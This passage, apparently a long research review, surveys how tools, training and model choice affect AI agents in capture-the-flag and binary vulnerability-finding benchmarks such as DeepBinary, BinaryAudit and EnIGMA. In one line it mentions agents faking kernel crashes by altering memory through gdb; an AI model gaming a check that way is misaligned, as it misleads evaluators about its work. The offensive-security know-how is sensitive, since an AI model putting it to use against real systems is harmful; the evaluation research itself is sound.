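Nearly half of the total gain came from AddressSanitizer and extra attempts, before the model had any tools. The remaining 0.23 is the combined effect of the four tools, room to reason in writing, and up to 16 steps in which the model could notice and correct a near miss. On a single attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. No run removed only the debugger or only Python, so their separate contributions can't be determined from these scores.

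All four models are long out of date. The project continued as Big Sleep, and Zhuo and colleagues credit the two systems with finding new vulnerabilities in the SQLite database software.

### EnIGMA and the agents compared with it

EnIGMA, with its debugger and connection commands, appeared in September 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark, compared with 40 for GPT-4 in the benchmark's original test. But *D-CIPHER* mentions that, besides interactive tools, EnIGMA used in-context learning (worked examples in the prompt) and had a language model summarise long command outputs for the main agent.

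*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes from published ablations that interactive tools improve performance. It makes this claim about four features together, based on ablations in at least two of the four papers it compares, so the claim doesn't show how much interactive tools help.

D-CIPHER seems a natural comparison for EnIGMA because it has no interactive tools. Its planner agent can run shell commands but can't write files or call Ghidra. The planner hands single jobs to executor agents, which can do both. All the agents can install packages from the internet, and the prompt names specialised command-line tools for each challenge category, such as one for attacking weak RSA encryption. If interactive tools were decisive, EnIGMA should score higher than D-CIPHER.

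Published results differ on whether D-CIPHER or EnIGMA scores higher. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the 200 university-level tasks in NYU CTF Bench (D-CIPHER's own abstract gives 22.0%) and EnIGMA 13.5%. It attributes D-CIPHER's lead to the division of work among agents. *CTFusion* (2026) ran both agents itself, with the same three models and three attempts per task, and EnIGMA did better. It solved 16.3% on average and D-CIPHER 12.6%, a difference of about seven tasks. In live contests, whose tasks were new, EnIGMA solved 7.2% and D-CIPHER 5.3%.

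The second comparison is better because the agents used the same models. But they still differ in their prompts, memory and number of models, so EnIGMA's lead doesn't show how much its debugger helped. *CTFusion* also lists interactive processes among the things current agents handle badly, although EnIGMA has commands made for them. D-CIPHER's developers tested a version without the planner, which shows what delegation contributes but not whether the tools helped.

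The 2025 paper *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* reports a more direct test, an ablation of an agent called CTFAgent. One of the agent's two modules supplies hints from a store of CTF knowledge, and the other provides an interactive environment with extra tools. With an ordinary command line and only basic tools in place of the second module, the agent completely solved 61% of tasks, down from 73%. The ablation removed the interactive environment and the extra tools together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 12-point drop. On some tasks, the agent with one module missing did worse than a simple baseline that had neither, so the modules apparently depend on each other.

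### A plain agent with an ordinary shell

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, took the opposite approach in December 2024. They banned interactive programs, including text editors, to keep the agent simple and reliable. Their agent ran shell commands and Python scripts, and wrote a short thought about the previous output before each command. GPT-4o did most of the work, and the reasoning model o1-preview wrote a plan partway through.

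The researchers installed whatever tools and Python packages they had seen the models try to use. The list includes a password cracker, a program that finds files hidden inside other files, and Z3, a solver of the kind used in symbolic execution. It doesn't include a debugger or a decompiler.

With five attempts per task, this agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The researchers had dropped 15 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, mostly because they relied on web resources that were no longer available. Dropping those tasks doesn't explain the agent's lead over EnIGMA, which solved at most 72 of the same 85. The five attempts might explain some of the lead, since GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten in an earlier, simpler version of the agent.

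Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their best agent at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added packages | 78 |
| No plan | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| The benchmark's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

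Without the packages, the agent solved three fewer tasks, which could be due to chance. The format of the commands mattered more. The best agent used a feature that forces the model's reply into a fixed structure, and it solved eight fewer tasks when that feature was removed. These figures probably understate the value of the packages, though, because an agent with five attempts and 30 turns has time to write its own script for a missing tool, and with a score of 95%, most of the tasks are too easy for a better tool to make a difference.

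### Why both findings can hold

Turtayev and colleagues concluded that agents don't need interactive tools to perform well. Their result supports this for InterCode-CTF, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless elsewhere, because few of the benchmark's tasks require them. After the exclusions, it contained 26 reverse-engineering tasks, of which the agent solved 25, and only one task in binary exploitation, where analysts most need to inspect a running process. The agent also often finished in one or two turns, which left little use for a debugger that lets it inspect a program before choosing the next command.

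Agents that have these tools still score much lower on harder benchmarks. Zhuo and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an extended version of EnIGMA's scaffold, including its interactive commands. The model solved 86.8% of the InterCode-CTF tasks, 30.0% of Cybench and 18.2% of NYU CTF Bench.

The choice of model also affects scores. In the earliest version of Palisade's agent, with one attempt per task, o1-preview solved 49 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the extended EnIGMA scaffold reached 85.7% on InterCode-CTF, also with one attempt per task, compared with the 72% reported for the original EnIGMA. So an agent with interactive tools can also do well on this benchmark, and the gap between the first two published scores is weak evidence about the tools' effect.

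A plain agent can still use tools through the shell. It can run gdb in batch mode, if gdb is installed, and use a Python script to interact with a remote service. Palisade's rule excluded programs that wait for input, but not debugging itself. So the two agents differed more in how conveniently they could work than in what they could do.

The benefit hasn't disappeared with newer models. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, a 2026 paper, tested GPT-5.2 with a raw shell, then added a layer of security tools. The tools raised the score from 54 to 68 on XBOW, a set of CTF-style web-hacking tasks. On GOAD, a practice network of Windows machines, the agent took over two machines with or without the tools.

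The 2026 paper attributes the contrast to different causes of failure. Agents failed many XBOW tasks because they lacked a suitable tool or used one badly, which better tools can fix, but on GOAD they had the tools and pursued the wrong line of attack for too long. With a planning component that decides when to abandon an approach, they compromised a third machine on GOAD and gained another nine points on XBOW. Both benchmarks test attacks on websites and networks, so the 14-point gain may not carry over to debuggers and compiled programs.

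### Better models with the same tools

If a model can't use a debugger well, training may help more than another tool. Zhuo and colleagues tested this in 2025 with CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 CTF tasks that run in isolated containers. Two open models produced the 486 successful runs, which covered 274 tasks, and the researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on them. Then they tested each size before and after training, in the extended EnIGMA scaffold. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved, with one attempt counted:

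| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |

Tools can't account for this gain, because every model had the same ones before and after training. The scores also don't show that the models learned to use the debugger. A trained model may still not use the special commands regularly, and it could have improved simply by writing better scripts. Cyber-Zero gives another reason for doubt. Its 32B model solved 33.4% of the same tasks after training only on simulated sessions, which contained no real debugger output, though it needed almost 20 times as many training runs.

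All six models tested on CTF-Dojo's training tasks did worst in binary exploitation, the category that the debugger commands should help most, even though the debugger was available throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 14.7% of the binary-exploitation tasks, compared with 41.5% of those in reverse engineering. Some tasks had published solutions, and when the researchers put one into the prompt as a hint, with the flag removed, Claude's binary-exploitation score rose to 20.9%. So part of the model's difficulty was working out how to attack the problem.

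Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) kept D-CIPHER's tools fixed and tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families, each with four prompting styles, on 88 reverse-engineering tasks. The choice of model affected the results most, and the best prompting style depended on the model. Newer and more expensive models weren't reliably better, so if an experimenter gives an agent a new tool and a newer model together, they can't even assume that the newer model helped.

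General-purpose agents have since surpassed many of the older benchmark results. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people worked on hard CTF tasks for up to eight hours, with advice from the best chatbots of August 2025. Even participants with a technical background found the tasks very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent such as Claude Code, which they only have to install. Again, the models improved and their setup also changed, from a chat window where a person had to run every command to a scaffold that runs the commands itself.

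### How many security agents have these tools

Debuggers and fuzzers are still rare in published security agents. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and recorded which tools each agent could use:

| Tool | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Documentation search | 38% |
| Penetration-testing frameworks | 25% |
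| Shell or interactive interpreter | 19% |
| Execution sandboxes | 17% |
| Binary-analysis frameworks | 6% |
| Debuggers | 4% |
| Fuzzers | 4% |
| Symbolic execution | 2% |

Some papers appear in several rows. By the survey's citations, 11 of the 100 use a debugger, a fuzzer or a binary-analysis framework. One of them, ClearAgent, looks for flaws in binaries. It records which functions it has visited and uses concrete inputs to check whether suspected bugs can occur.

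The shares are low partly because the survey is broad. It includes agents that sort security alerts, check smart contracts or write threat reports, which have no use for a debugger. Nie and colleagues also recorded only what a paper explicitly describes, so an agent that ran gdb from its shell might not count. For example, their list of debugger users omits Cyber-Zero despite its simulated debugger commands.

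## How much does a disassembler or decompiler add?

None of the capture-the-flag ablations removed only the disassembler or replaced one product with another. A research team did both in 2026 with DeepBinary, a benchmark in which agents look for unknown flaws in the Windows kernel. An agent found 67% fewer bugs without its disassembler server than with Ghidra, and 37% fewer without symbols. It found about a fifth more with IDA Pro or Binary Ninja than with Ghidra, but that gain may not apply to other programs.

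### How DeepBinary works

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* describes a benchmark in which each test, called a campaign, assigns one agent to one of 12 Windows binaries. All 12 run in the kernel, so a memory error can crash the whole computer or give an ordinary user kernel privileges. Six handle file systems and disks, three handle network traffic, and three answer requests from local programs. The smallest has 1,097 functions and the largest 34,984. The agent's task is to cause as many distinct crashes as it can. The prompt includes the binary's name and the Windows version, but no hints about where to look or what kind of flaw to expect.

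The agent works with two virtual machines that have no internet connection. One runs Windows with the binary under study, and the other runs a debugger attached to the first machine's kernel. The agent itself can reach only its model provider, so it can't look up Microsoft's published fixes. It has three tool servers:

- a disassembler server (Ghidra, IDA Pro or Binary Ninja), which decompiles and disassembles functions, searches the binary and lists the places that refer to a function;
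- a WinDbg server, which passes on only commands that inspect the kernel;
- a control server, which copies files to the test machine, runs programs there as an ordinary user, attaches disk images and restarts the machine.

The limit on WinDbg prevents the kind of fake crash that Pu and colleagues saw when agents changed kernel memory through gdb. The prompt contains no code, so the agent has to request it a piece at a time.

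Each campaign has a fixed budget of output tokens, including the model's reasoning. The researchers limited tokens rather than time because running time depends on how fast a provider serves its model. The scaffold keeps the agent working until the budget runs out, so no agent gains or loses by stopping early.

For every bug it claims, the agent saves a program that causes the crash and a written explanation of the cause. An automated judge rebuilds the program and runs it on four fresh pairs of machines. For most binaries, two of the four pairs use a Windows checking tool that makes memory errors crash immediately. A language model then compares the explanation with the crash records and labels the bug valid or invalid. It also marks the report as a duplicate if a single minimal fix would block both that bug and one reported earlier.

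To test the judge, the researchers attached wrong explanations to 30 real crashes, and the judge rejected all 30 explanations. It also recognised 48 reports of ten known bugs as duplicates. People still corrected 54 of its 892 verdicts in the tool experiment, nearly all on severity or duplicates. The judge uses GPT-6 Sol, the OpenAI model under test. That matters little for the tool experiment, because the judge graded every condition the same way, and a bias towards reports by the same model wouldn't favour one disassembler over another.

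### Five tool conditions

The tool experiment covered only GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex, because its 120 new campaigns alone cost $27,500 in tokens. A run consisted of 12 campaigns, one per binary, each with a budget of 2 million output tokens. The last two columns compare each condition with Ghidra:

| Condition | Runs | Mean unique bugs per run | Ratio to Ghidra | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
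| Ghidra, with symbols | 3 | 70 | 1 | |
| IDA Pro, with symbols | 3 | 85 | 1.22 | 0.97–1.93 |
| Binary Ninja, with symbols | 3 | 87 | 1.24 | 0.98–2.00 |
| Ghidra, no symbols | 1 | 44 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.96 |
| No disassembler server | 1 | 23 | 0.33 | 0.17–0.43 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap. The researchers drew 12 binaries at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio. They did this many times, and the range of results indicates how strongly the ratio depends on the choice of binaries. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

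For IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, the interval only just includes 1. About two-thirds of each product's gain came from the same two binaries: the driver for the default file system and the kernel's graphics component. Samples that leave out both binaries show a much smaller advantage.

On these 12 binaries, though, the advantage was consistent. The worst run with IDA Pro found 79 bugs and the worst with Binary Ninja 76, while the best with Ghidra found 75. If the product made no difference, the three Ghidra runs would come last of the nine by luck only once in 84 times. So the products probably did differ on this set. It remains uncertain whether they would differ on another set of binaries, and the intervals also leave room for a gain of nearly 100%. (Binary Ninja's maker, Vector 35, donated the licences for its product.)

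The result also depends on the token budget. After 1 million tokens per campaign, the means were 46 bugs with Ghidra, 46 with IDA Pro and 41 with Binary Ninja, so a test that stopped there would have found no advantage over Ghidra. A longer test might have found a smaller advantage, because GPT-6 Sol was still finding bugs with Ghidra. In a separate comparison of models with a budget of 3 million tokens, it found 22 bugs in the second million and 43 in the third. The researchers didn't run the commercial products that long.

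The loss from removing the disassembler server is much better established, since the whole interval lies far below 1. The researchers made only one run without the server, and a bootstrap over binaries doesn't account for chance differences between runs. But with each of the three products, the best and worst runs differed by at most 21% of the mean, so chance is unlikely to explain a 67% drop. In six of the 12 campaigns without the server, the agent found nothing.

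The removal was also only partial. The agent lost the decompiler, the search functions and the cross-references (lists of the places that call a function or use a piece of data), but it could still disassemble code in WinDbg and write its own scripts in a shell. The 67% therefore measures what the lost features add for an agent that can still read raw instructions in a debugger. An agent with no way to read the code would probably do worse.

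### What symbols add

Microsoft publishes symbols for Windows, so an analyst can see many of the original function names without the source code. Most commercial software comes without symbols. The condition without symbols is therefore closer to ordinary reverse engineering, and the 44 bugs found that way may be a better guide than the 70 found with symbols to what the agent would find in another vendor's product.

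This loss is less certain than the loss from removing the server. Its interval reaches 0.96, and it also rests on one run. But 44 bugs is clearly fewer than any Ghidra run with symbols found. Those three runs found 209 in total and none found more than 75, so each found at least 59.

The loss came entirely from the file-system and disk drivers. In the other six binaries, the agent found slightly more bugs without symbols (ratio 1.12), but the interval of 0.56 to 2.62 is too wide to show an effect in either direction. In line with the overall result, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) found on a different benchmark that stripping symbols reduced agents' performance, while compiler optimisation had little effect.

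### How the tools changed the agent's work

DeepBinary's logs show at which stage the bugs were lost. The number of unique bugs is the number of experiments, times the share that crash the kernel, times the number of unique bugs per crash. An experiment is one command run on the test machine or one specially made disk image attached to it.

| Condition | Experiments per campaign | Crashes per 100 experiments | Unique bugs per 100 crashes | Tokens before the first bug (median) |
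|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 774 | 2.7 | 27 | 160,000 |
| IDA Pro | 741 | 3.1 | 31 | 227,000 |
| Binary Ninja | 696 | 2.9 | 36 | 276,000 |
| No symbols | 936 | 1.4 | 28 | 274,000 |
| No disassembler server | 1,011 | 1.0 | 19 | 651,000 |

Without the Ghidra server, GPT-6 Sol ran 31% more experiments but crashed the kernel less than half as often. It apparently tried more inputs to make up for not seeing the code, but most of them failed. Its crashes also led to fewer distinct bugs. The figure for the first bug understates the delay because it excludes the six campaigns that found no bugs.

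Without symbols, the agent again ran more experiments and the crash rate halved, but a crash was about as likely as before to reveal a new bug. Symbol names therefore seem to help the agent decide what to test, but it could work out the cause of a crash without them.

With the commercial products, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, the agent ran fewer experiments and got more out of each crash, especially with Binary Ninja. The crash rate also rose in the two binaries that accounted for most of the gain. For the graphics component, it went from 1.3 crashes per 100 experiments with Ghidra to 4.6 with IDA Pro and 5.2 with Binary Ninja.

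Ghidra led to the first bug soonest but had the lowest total of the three. Stopping each campaign at its first success would have reversed the ranking of the products.

One possible reason for the differences is how the products show the fields of a record. A decompiler that knows a record's layout can restore field names that the compiler replaced with distances in memory. These two lines, invented for illustration, could be output for the same instruction:

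```c
if (*(uint *)(param_1 + 0x18) < length)     /* field as a distance */
if (request->buffer_size < length)          /* field by name */
```

The named version shows that the program compares a length with a buffer's size. The researchers compared the three products on 3,873 functions that all of them had decompiled in full. Ghidra named the field in 2% of such memory accesses, Binary Ninja in 9% and IDA Pro in 14%. Casts, which are explicit type conversions like `(uint *)` above, appeared on 31% of Ghidra's lines, 24% of IDA Pro's and almost none of Binary Ninja's.

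This explanation is plausible but untested. IDA Pro named more fields than Binary Ninja, yet the agent found slightly fewer bugs with it. The tool server for Ghidra also offered 60 tool functions, while the one for IDA Pro offered 38. With Binary Ninja, the agent read about 1,080 program functions per campaign instead of about 800. To isolate the effect of field names, an experimenter would have to add the missing names to Ghidra's output and repeat the runs.

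### Reading the faulty function is not enough

Before the tool experiment, the researchers compared seven models with the same Ghidra server, symbols and debugger, on a budget of 3 million output tokens per campaign:

| Model | Agent software | Unique bugs | Share of reports that were unique bugs | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 116 | 84% | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 56 | 86% | $9,788 |
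| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 25 | 60% | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | 19 | 79% | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 15 | 47% | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 13 | 50% | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | 4 | 57% | $92 |

The best model found 29 times as many bugs as the worst (116 versus 4), while GPT-6 Sol found less than four times as many in its best tool condition as in its worst. Each model had only one campaign per binary. The agent software also differed between models, but the five that ran in Codex included both the best and the worst.

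The weaker models missed bugs even in code they had read. The 248 findings in this comparison come from 154 faulty functions, and each model had decompiled or disassembled between 47% and 89% of them. GLM 5.3 read 113 and reported a bug in 13, while Claude Opus 5 read only 90 and reported a bug in 52. Across all campaigns, the number of bugs an agent found had almost no correlation with the number of functions it read (−0.04) and a weak correlation with the number of experiments it ran (0.29).

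The same pattern holds for the 110 of the 248 findings that still crashed the version of Windows Microsoft released in September 2026, nine months after the version tested. For 77 of these, at least one other model had read the affected function by the same point in its budget but never reported a bug in it.

A log entry shows only that a function appeared in the tool's output, and the model may have been looking for something else. Still, in many of these misses the disassembler had already output the flawed code, so a better tool could have helped only by making the flaw easier to recognise.

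All seven models together also missed most of the flaws that Microsoft fixed. Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the 12 binaries between January and September 2026, and the agents' findings matched 58 of those fixes. A model could have recalled some fixes from its training data, but based on dates, the researchers calculated that this could apply to at most 27 of the 248 findings.

### What navigation adds to a decompiler

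Removing DeepBinary's disassembler server took away both the decompiler and the navigation tools. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), kept the decompiler and varied the rest. The agents all used IDA Pro and looked for one class of memory error in 20 components of Windows services, where the researchers had confirmed 64 faulty functions.

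With only the tools for decompiling, disassembling and looking up functions, Codex with GPT-5.4 found 61 of the 64, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found 49. The full set of tools added cross-references, help with indirect calls, and information about how to start and call each service. An indirect call takes its destination from a table while the program runs, so the decompiled code alone may not show which function comes next. With the full set, Codex found all 64 and Claude Code found 62. Claude Code's false reports fell from 17 to 4, while Codex's rose from 5 to 7.

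So Codex needed little more than a decompiler for this task, whereas Claude Code found 13 more functions with the extra tools. The task was easier than DeepBinary's because the prompt named the class of error. The scores probably also overstate the agents' ability. The researchers compiled the list of 64 partly from these agents' reports, so it may omit flaws that every agent missed, and they counted the best of three runs for each component.

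### BinaryAudit

Finding a planted backdoor is a narrower task than finding unknown bugs, and the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. For the BinaryAudit benchmark, Grabowski and colleagues at the company Quesma hid backdoors by hand in open-source network programs. The agent gets a stripped binary, Ghidra, Radare2 (a free disassembler) and some basic command-line tools. It must say whether the program contains a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the function that holds it. The researchers judged that a skilled human could spot these backdoors relatively easily.

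Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the detection tasks, the best result at the time, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. Across models, 28% of the answers on clean binaries reported a backdoor or other problem that wasn't there. Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with 49% detection and 17% false alarms. If a company used that model to screen a thousand programs, one of which had a backdoor, it would get about 170 false alarms and have an even chance of catching the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues put the acceptable rate of false alarms below 0.001%.

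Operating the tools was not the difficulty. For GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest reasoning effort, Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* gives the results of three attempts at each of 33 tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompile a program with Ghidra or Radare2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise a clean binary | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
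| Find a backdoor | 19 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The model never failed to run the decompiler, but it still missed eight backdoors on every attempt. Three of them were in the login checks of a remote-access program. Grabowski and colleagues note that agents struggle when a backdoor resembles a legitimate way in, and a search for suspicious function calls is unlikely to expose such a backdoor. The model raised no false alarms in 24 attempts, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true rate could still be above 10%.

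Models with the same tools detected far more backdoors at higher reasoning effort. Quesma reports that GPT-5.2 Codex detected 9% of the backdoors without its highest effort setting and 46% with it, while GPT-5.4 went from 2% to 18%. The newest models on Quesma's list date from early 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

BinaryAudit doesn't measure how much a commercial decompiler would help an agent. Grabowski and colleagues excluded Go programs after Ghidra failed on a large web server. Radare2 produced poor code for the same server and IDA Pro handled it well, but this was a single program, which they had loaded themselves. The free tools also had trouble with Rust, although agents solved some of those tasks. A gap like the one on the web server could matter far more than the one-fifth gain in DeepBinary, since an agent can't use reasoning to make up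 for code that the decompiler got wrong. All of DeepBinary's targets are part of Windows, so its average can't show how products compare on Go or Rust.

### Decompiled code alongside other evidence

Some developers give the model a second view of the program to make up for what a decompiler loses. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for memory accesses outside the intended bounds. It uses the free decompiler RetDec to turn a stripped binary into both C-like code and LLVM IR, an intermediate language used inside compilers. The C-like code is short and shows the program's logic, but it reduces many memory accesses to expressions such as `param_2 + 0x48`, which hide what object the program is using. The LLVM IR shows every load, store and address calculation, but it adds a great many temporary variables.

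Veritas works in three stages. First, a program that doesn't use a language model traces data from the input of the program being tested to risky memory operations. A language model then reads the functions along each trace. It gets both views of the functions at the two ends, but only the C-like code for those in between. Finally, other agents run the tested program under a debugger to confirm or reject each suspected bug.

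Veritas found 18 of 20 known flaws in open-source programs. Claude Code found 5 with the same stripped binaries and analysis tools, and with instructions written for this type of flaw. The two systems differ in several ways, including the model (GPT-5.4 in Veritas and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code). Zheng and colleagues didn't test Veritas with the C-like code alone, so we don't know how much the second view contributes.

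They measured the tracing step separately. Following calls from function to function could reach all the faulty code, but only by collecting about 409 functions per case. It correctly connected the input to the fault in 6 of the 20 cases, while the tracer did so in all 20 with about five functions each. This is good evidence that the tracer selects the right code, but it doesn't measure how many more flaws the model finds as a result.

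Both of Veritas's misses came from the decompiler. RetDec failed to recover part of the code that sets up a function's local data, so the model assumed that a block of memory was smaller than it was. The second view couldn't correct the mistake because RetDec had also produced that view, which was missing the same code. The agents in the debugging stage didn't catch the mistake either. They confirmed that the program could write as much data as the model had predicted, but the data fitted into the real block, which led to two false alarms.

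Zheng and colleagues also gave agents the original source code, the best output a decompiler could produce. Claude Code found 7 of the 20 flaws that way, and Codex with GPT-5.4 found 5. With general instructions for reviewing C code, Claude Code found 5, the same number as with stripped binaries and decompiled code. A perfect decompiler would therefore have helped Claude Code very little on these tasks. It might help more with commercial software, because Zheng and colleagues compiled their programs without optimisation, which keeps the machine code close to the source.

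## Is it better to fetch code through tool calls or to receive it all at once?

The agents in DeepBinary had to request each function they wanted to read. A scaffold can instead decompile the whole program in advance and put all the code in the prompt. *Humans vs. Machines* tried both methods with nine models on two small binaries. The weaker models understood far more when they received everything at once, because several of them could read decompiled code but were bad at fetching it. The strongest models already matched top human analysts when they used tools, so they had little to gain from receiving all the code at once. The code of many large programs doesn't fit in a prompt, so agents have to fetch it through tools.

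### Two binaries and 48 people

The binaries and the human scores come from an earlier study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), in which Basque, Doria and colleagues watched 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineer both programs, for about 109 hours in all. RPC is a service with its own message format and encryption, and Secrets manages encrypted files. The participants had IDA Pro but no debugger, and afterwards wrote a report on how the program worked and how to get its flag.

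Each participant also had help from a language model on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The model could summarise a function, recognise a known algorithm, suggest names or look for flaws, while the person decided what to examine next. With this help, novices gained understanding about 98% faster, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and false claims about vulnerabilities misled some of them.

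*Humans vs. Machines*, which shares several researchers with that study, gave the same programs to agents working alone. Every model used the same tool server, which provided 61 IDA Pro functions but no way to run the program. The prompt described the task but suggested no strategy. Each model made five attempts per binary and ended each with a report, which could earn seven points for seven facts about the program. GPT-5.1 graded the reports and agreed with human graders on 94.5% of 200 sampled answers.

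These are the average scores out of seven, before the researchers changed anything:

| Group or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
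| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The study calls the other three models "frontier", although one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is much older than the other two.

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top people on both programs, meaning the data rule out an average score more than one point lower. They were also much faster, taking about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 minutes for the top people on RPC and 47 on Secrets. This was even though the researchers chose those people partly for speed, ranking them by points per unit of time.

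The ranking covered all 48 participants, including those who had a model's help on the program in question, so the top ten may not represent unaided people. If anything, including them made the standard harder to reach. A more serious concern is that both programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen the code, though not the scoring questions, which the researchers never published.

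The result may also not extend to harder programs. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested five leading models on 19 private programs that averaged 16,900 lines and contained tricks to hinder analysis. The best agent fully solved only 31.5%.

### Better code through the same calls, or all the code at once

The researchers then ran two separate experiments that changed how the code reached the models. In one, they altered the tool server so that a call to decompile a function returned its original source code, but the agent still had to choose which functions to request. This experiment therefore indicates roughly how much a perfect decompiler could add.

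In the other, they removed the tools and put the whole program into the prompt. They did this five times, with the output of four decompilers and with IDA Pro's disassembly. The table gives the average change in score across all nine models, compared with the ordinary tool server:

| Code | How the model got it | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Tool calls | +0.80 | +0.58 |
| IDA Pro, decompiled | All in the prompt | +2.09 | +0.84 |
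| Ghidra, decompiled | All in the prompt | +1.93 | +0.20* |
| angr, decompiled | All in the prompt | +1.93 | +0.40* |
| r2dec, decompiled | All in the prompt | +0.76 | −0.20* |
| IDA Pro, disassembled | All in the prompt | +0.51* | −0.51* |

An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

On RPC, receiving ordinary decompiled code all at once helped far more than fetching the original source in small portions. Many models scored badly there because they didn't fetch the right code or didn't put the pieces together, and better names and types couldn't fix either problem. On Secrets, the two changes helped by similar amounts. No model received the original source all at once, so we don't know whether the two gains would add together.

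Having the whole program in view wasn't enough by itself, though. IDA Pro's disassembly also contains the whole program but produced no reliable gain on either one tested. IDA Pro's decompiler was the only one whose output helped on both, but Ghidra's was nearly as good on RPC. This is weak evidence for preferring IDA Pro, the commercial product, as is its advantage of about a fifth in DeepBinary's bug counts.

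For disassembly, the results table in *Humans vs. Machines* marks the frontier group's gain of 0.67 points on RPC as highly significant, but the paper's text reports no significant effect for that group. The text is more believable, because larger gains in the same group, including 1.47 points with angr, weren't significant, and most of the 0.67 must come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores varied widely from run to run.

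### Which models gained

The six open-weight models gained 2.73 points on RPC and 1.37 on Secrets with IDA Pro's decompiled code in the prompt. The frontier models' scores changed by +0.80 and −0.20, and both changes could be chance. Gemma 4 showed the clearest gain. It scored 3.2 on RPC with tools, which was below the middle group of people, and 6.8 with the whole program in the prompt. With Ghidra's decompiled code instead of IDA Pro's, it scored 7.0, full marks on all five attempts.

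I would not read this as a difference between open and closed models, because the best models had almost no room to improve. 

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 started at 6.8 and 6.6 out of 7 on RPC, so together they could gain at most 0.6 points. The three frontier models gained 2.4 points in total, so at least 1.8 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one that did badly with tools. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also started at 6.6, so it had about as little room to improve as the two best closed models.

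The same arithmetic gives a minimum for how much the weakest models improved. The six open-weight models gained 16.4 points in total on RPC. Gemma 4 accounts for 3.6 of them, Kimi K3 for at most 0.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for at most 3.4. That leaves at least 9 points for Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS, an average of at least three each. All three had scored almost nothing with tools, but they could read a good part of the program when they received it all at once.

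An evaluator who tested Gemma 4 only with the tool server would therefore have badly underestimated it.

Some strong models did worse without tools. On Secrets, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro both scored lower when the prompt contained r2dec's output, and Kimi K3 also scored lower with the disassembly. In each case, every attempt without tools scored below every attempt with them. But with tools, these models had access to IDA Pro's decompiler, so removing the tools also left them with worse code. The drop therefore doesn't show that fetching is better for a strong model when the code is equally good.

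### Reports with nothing behind them

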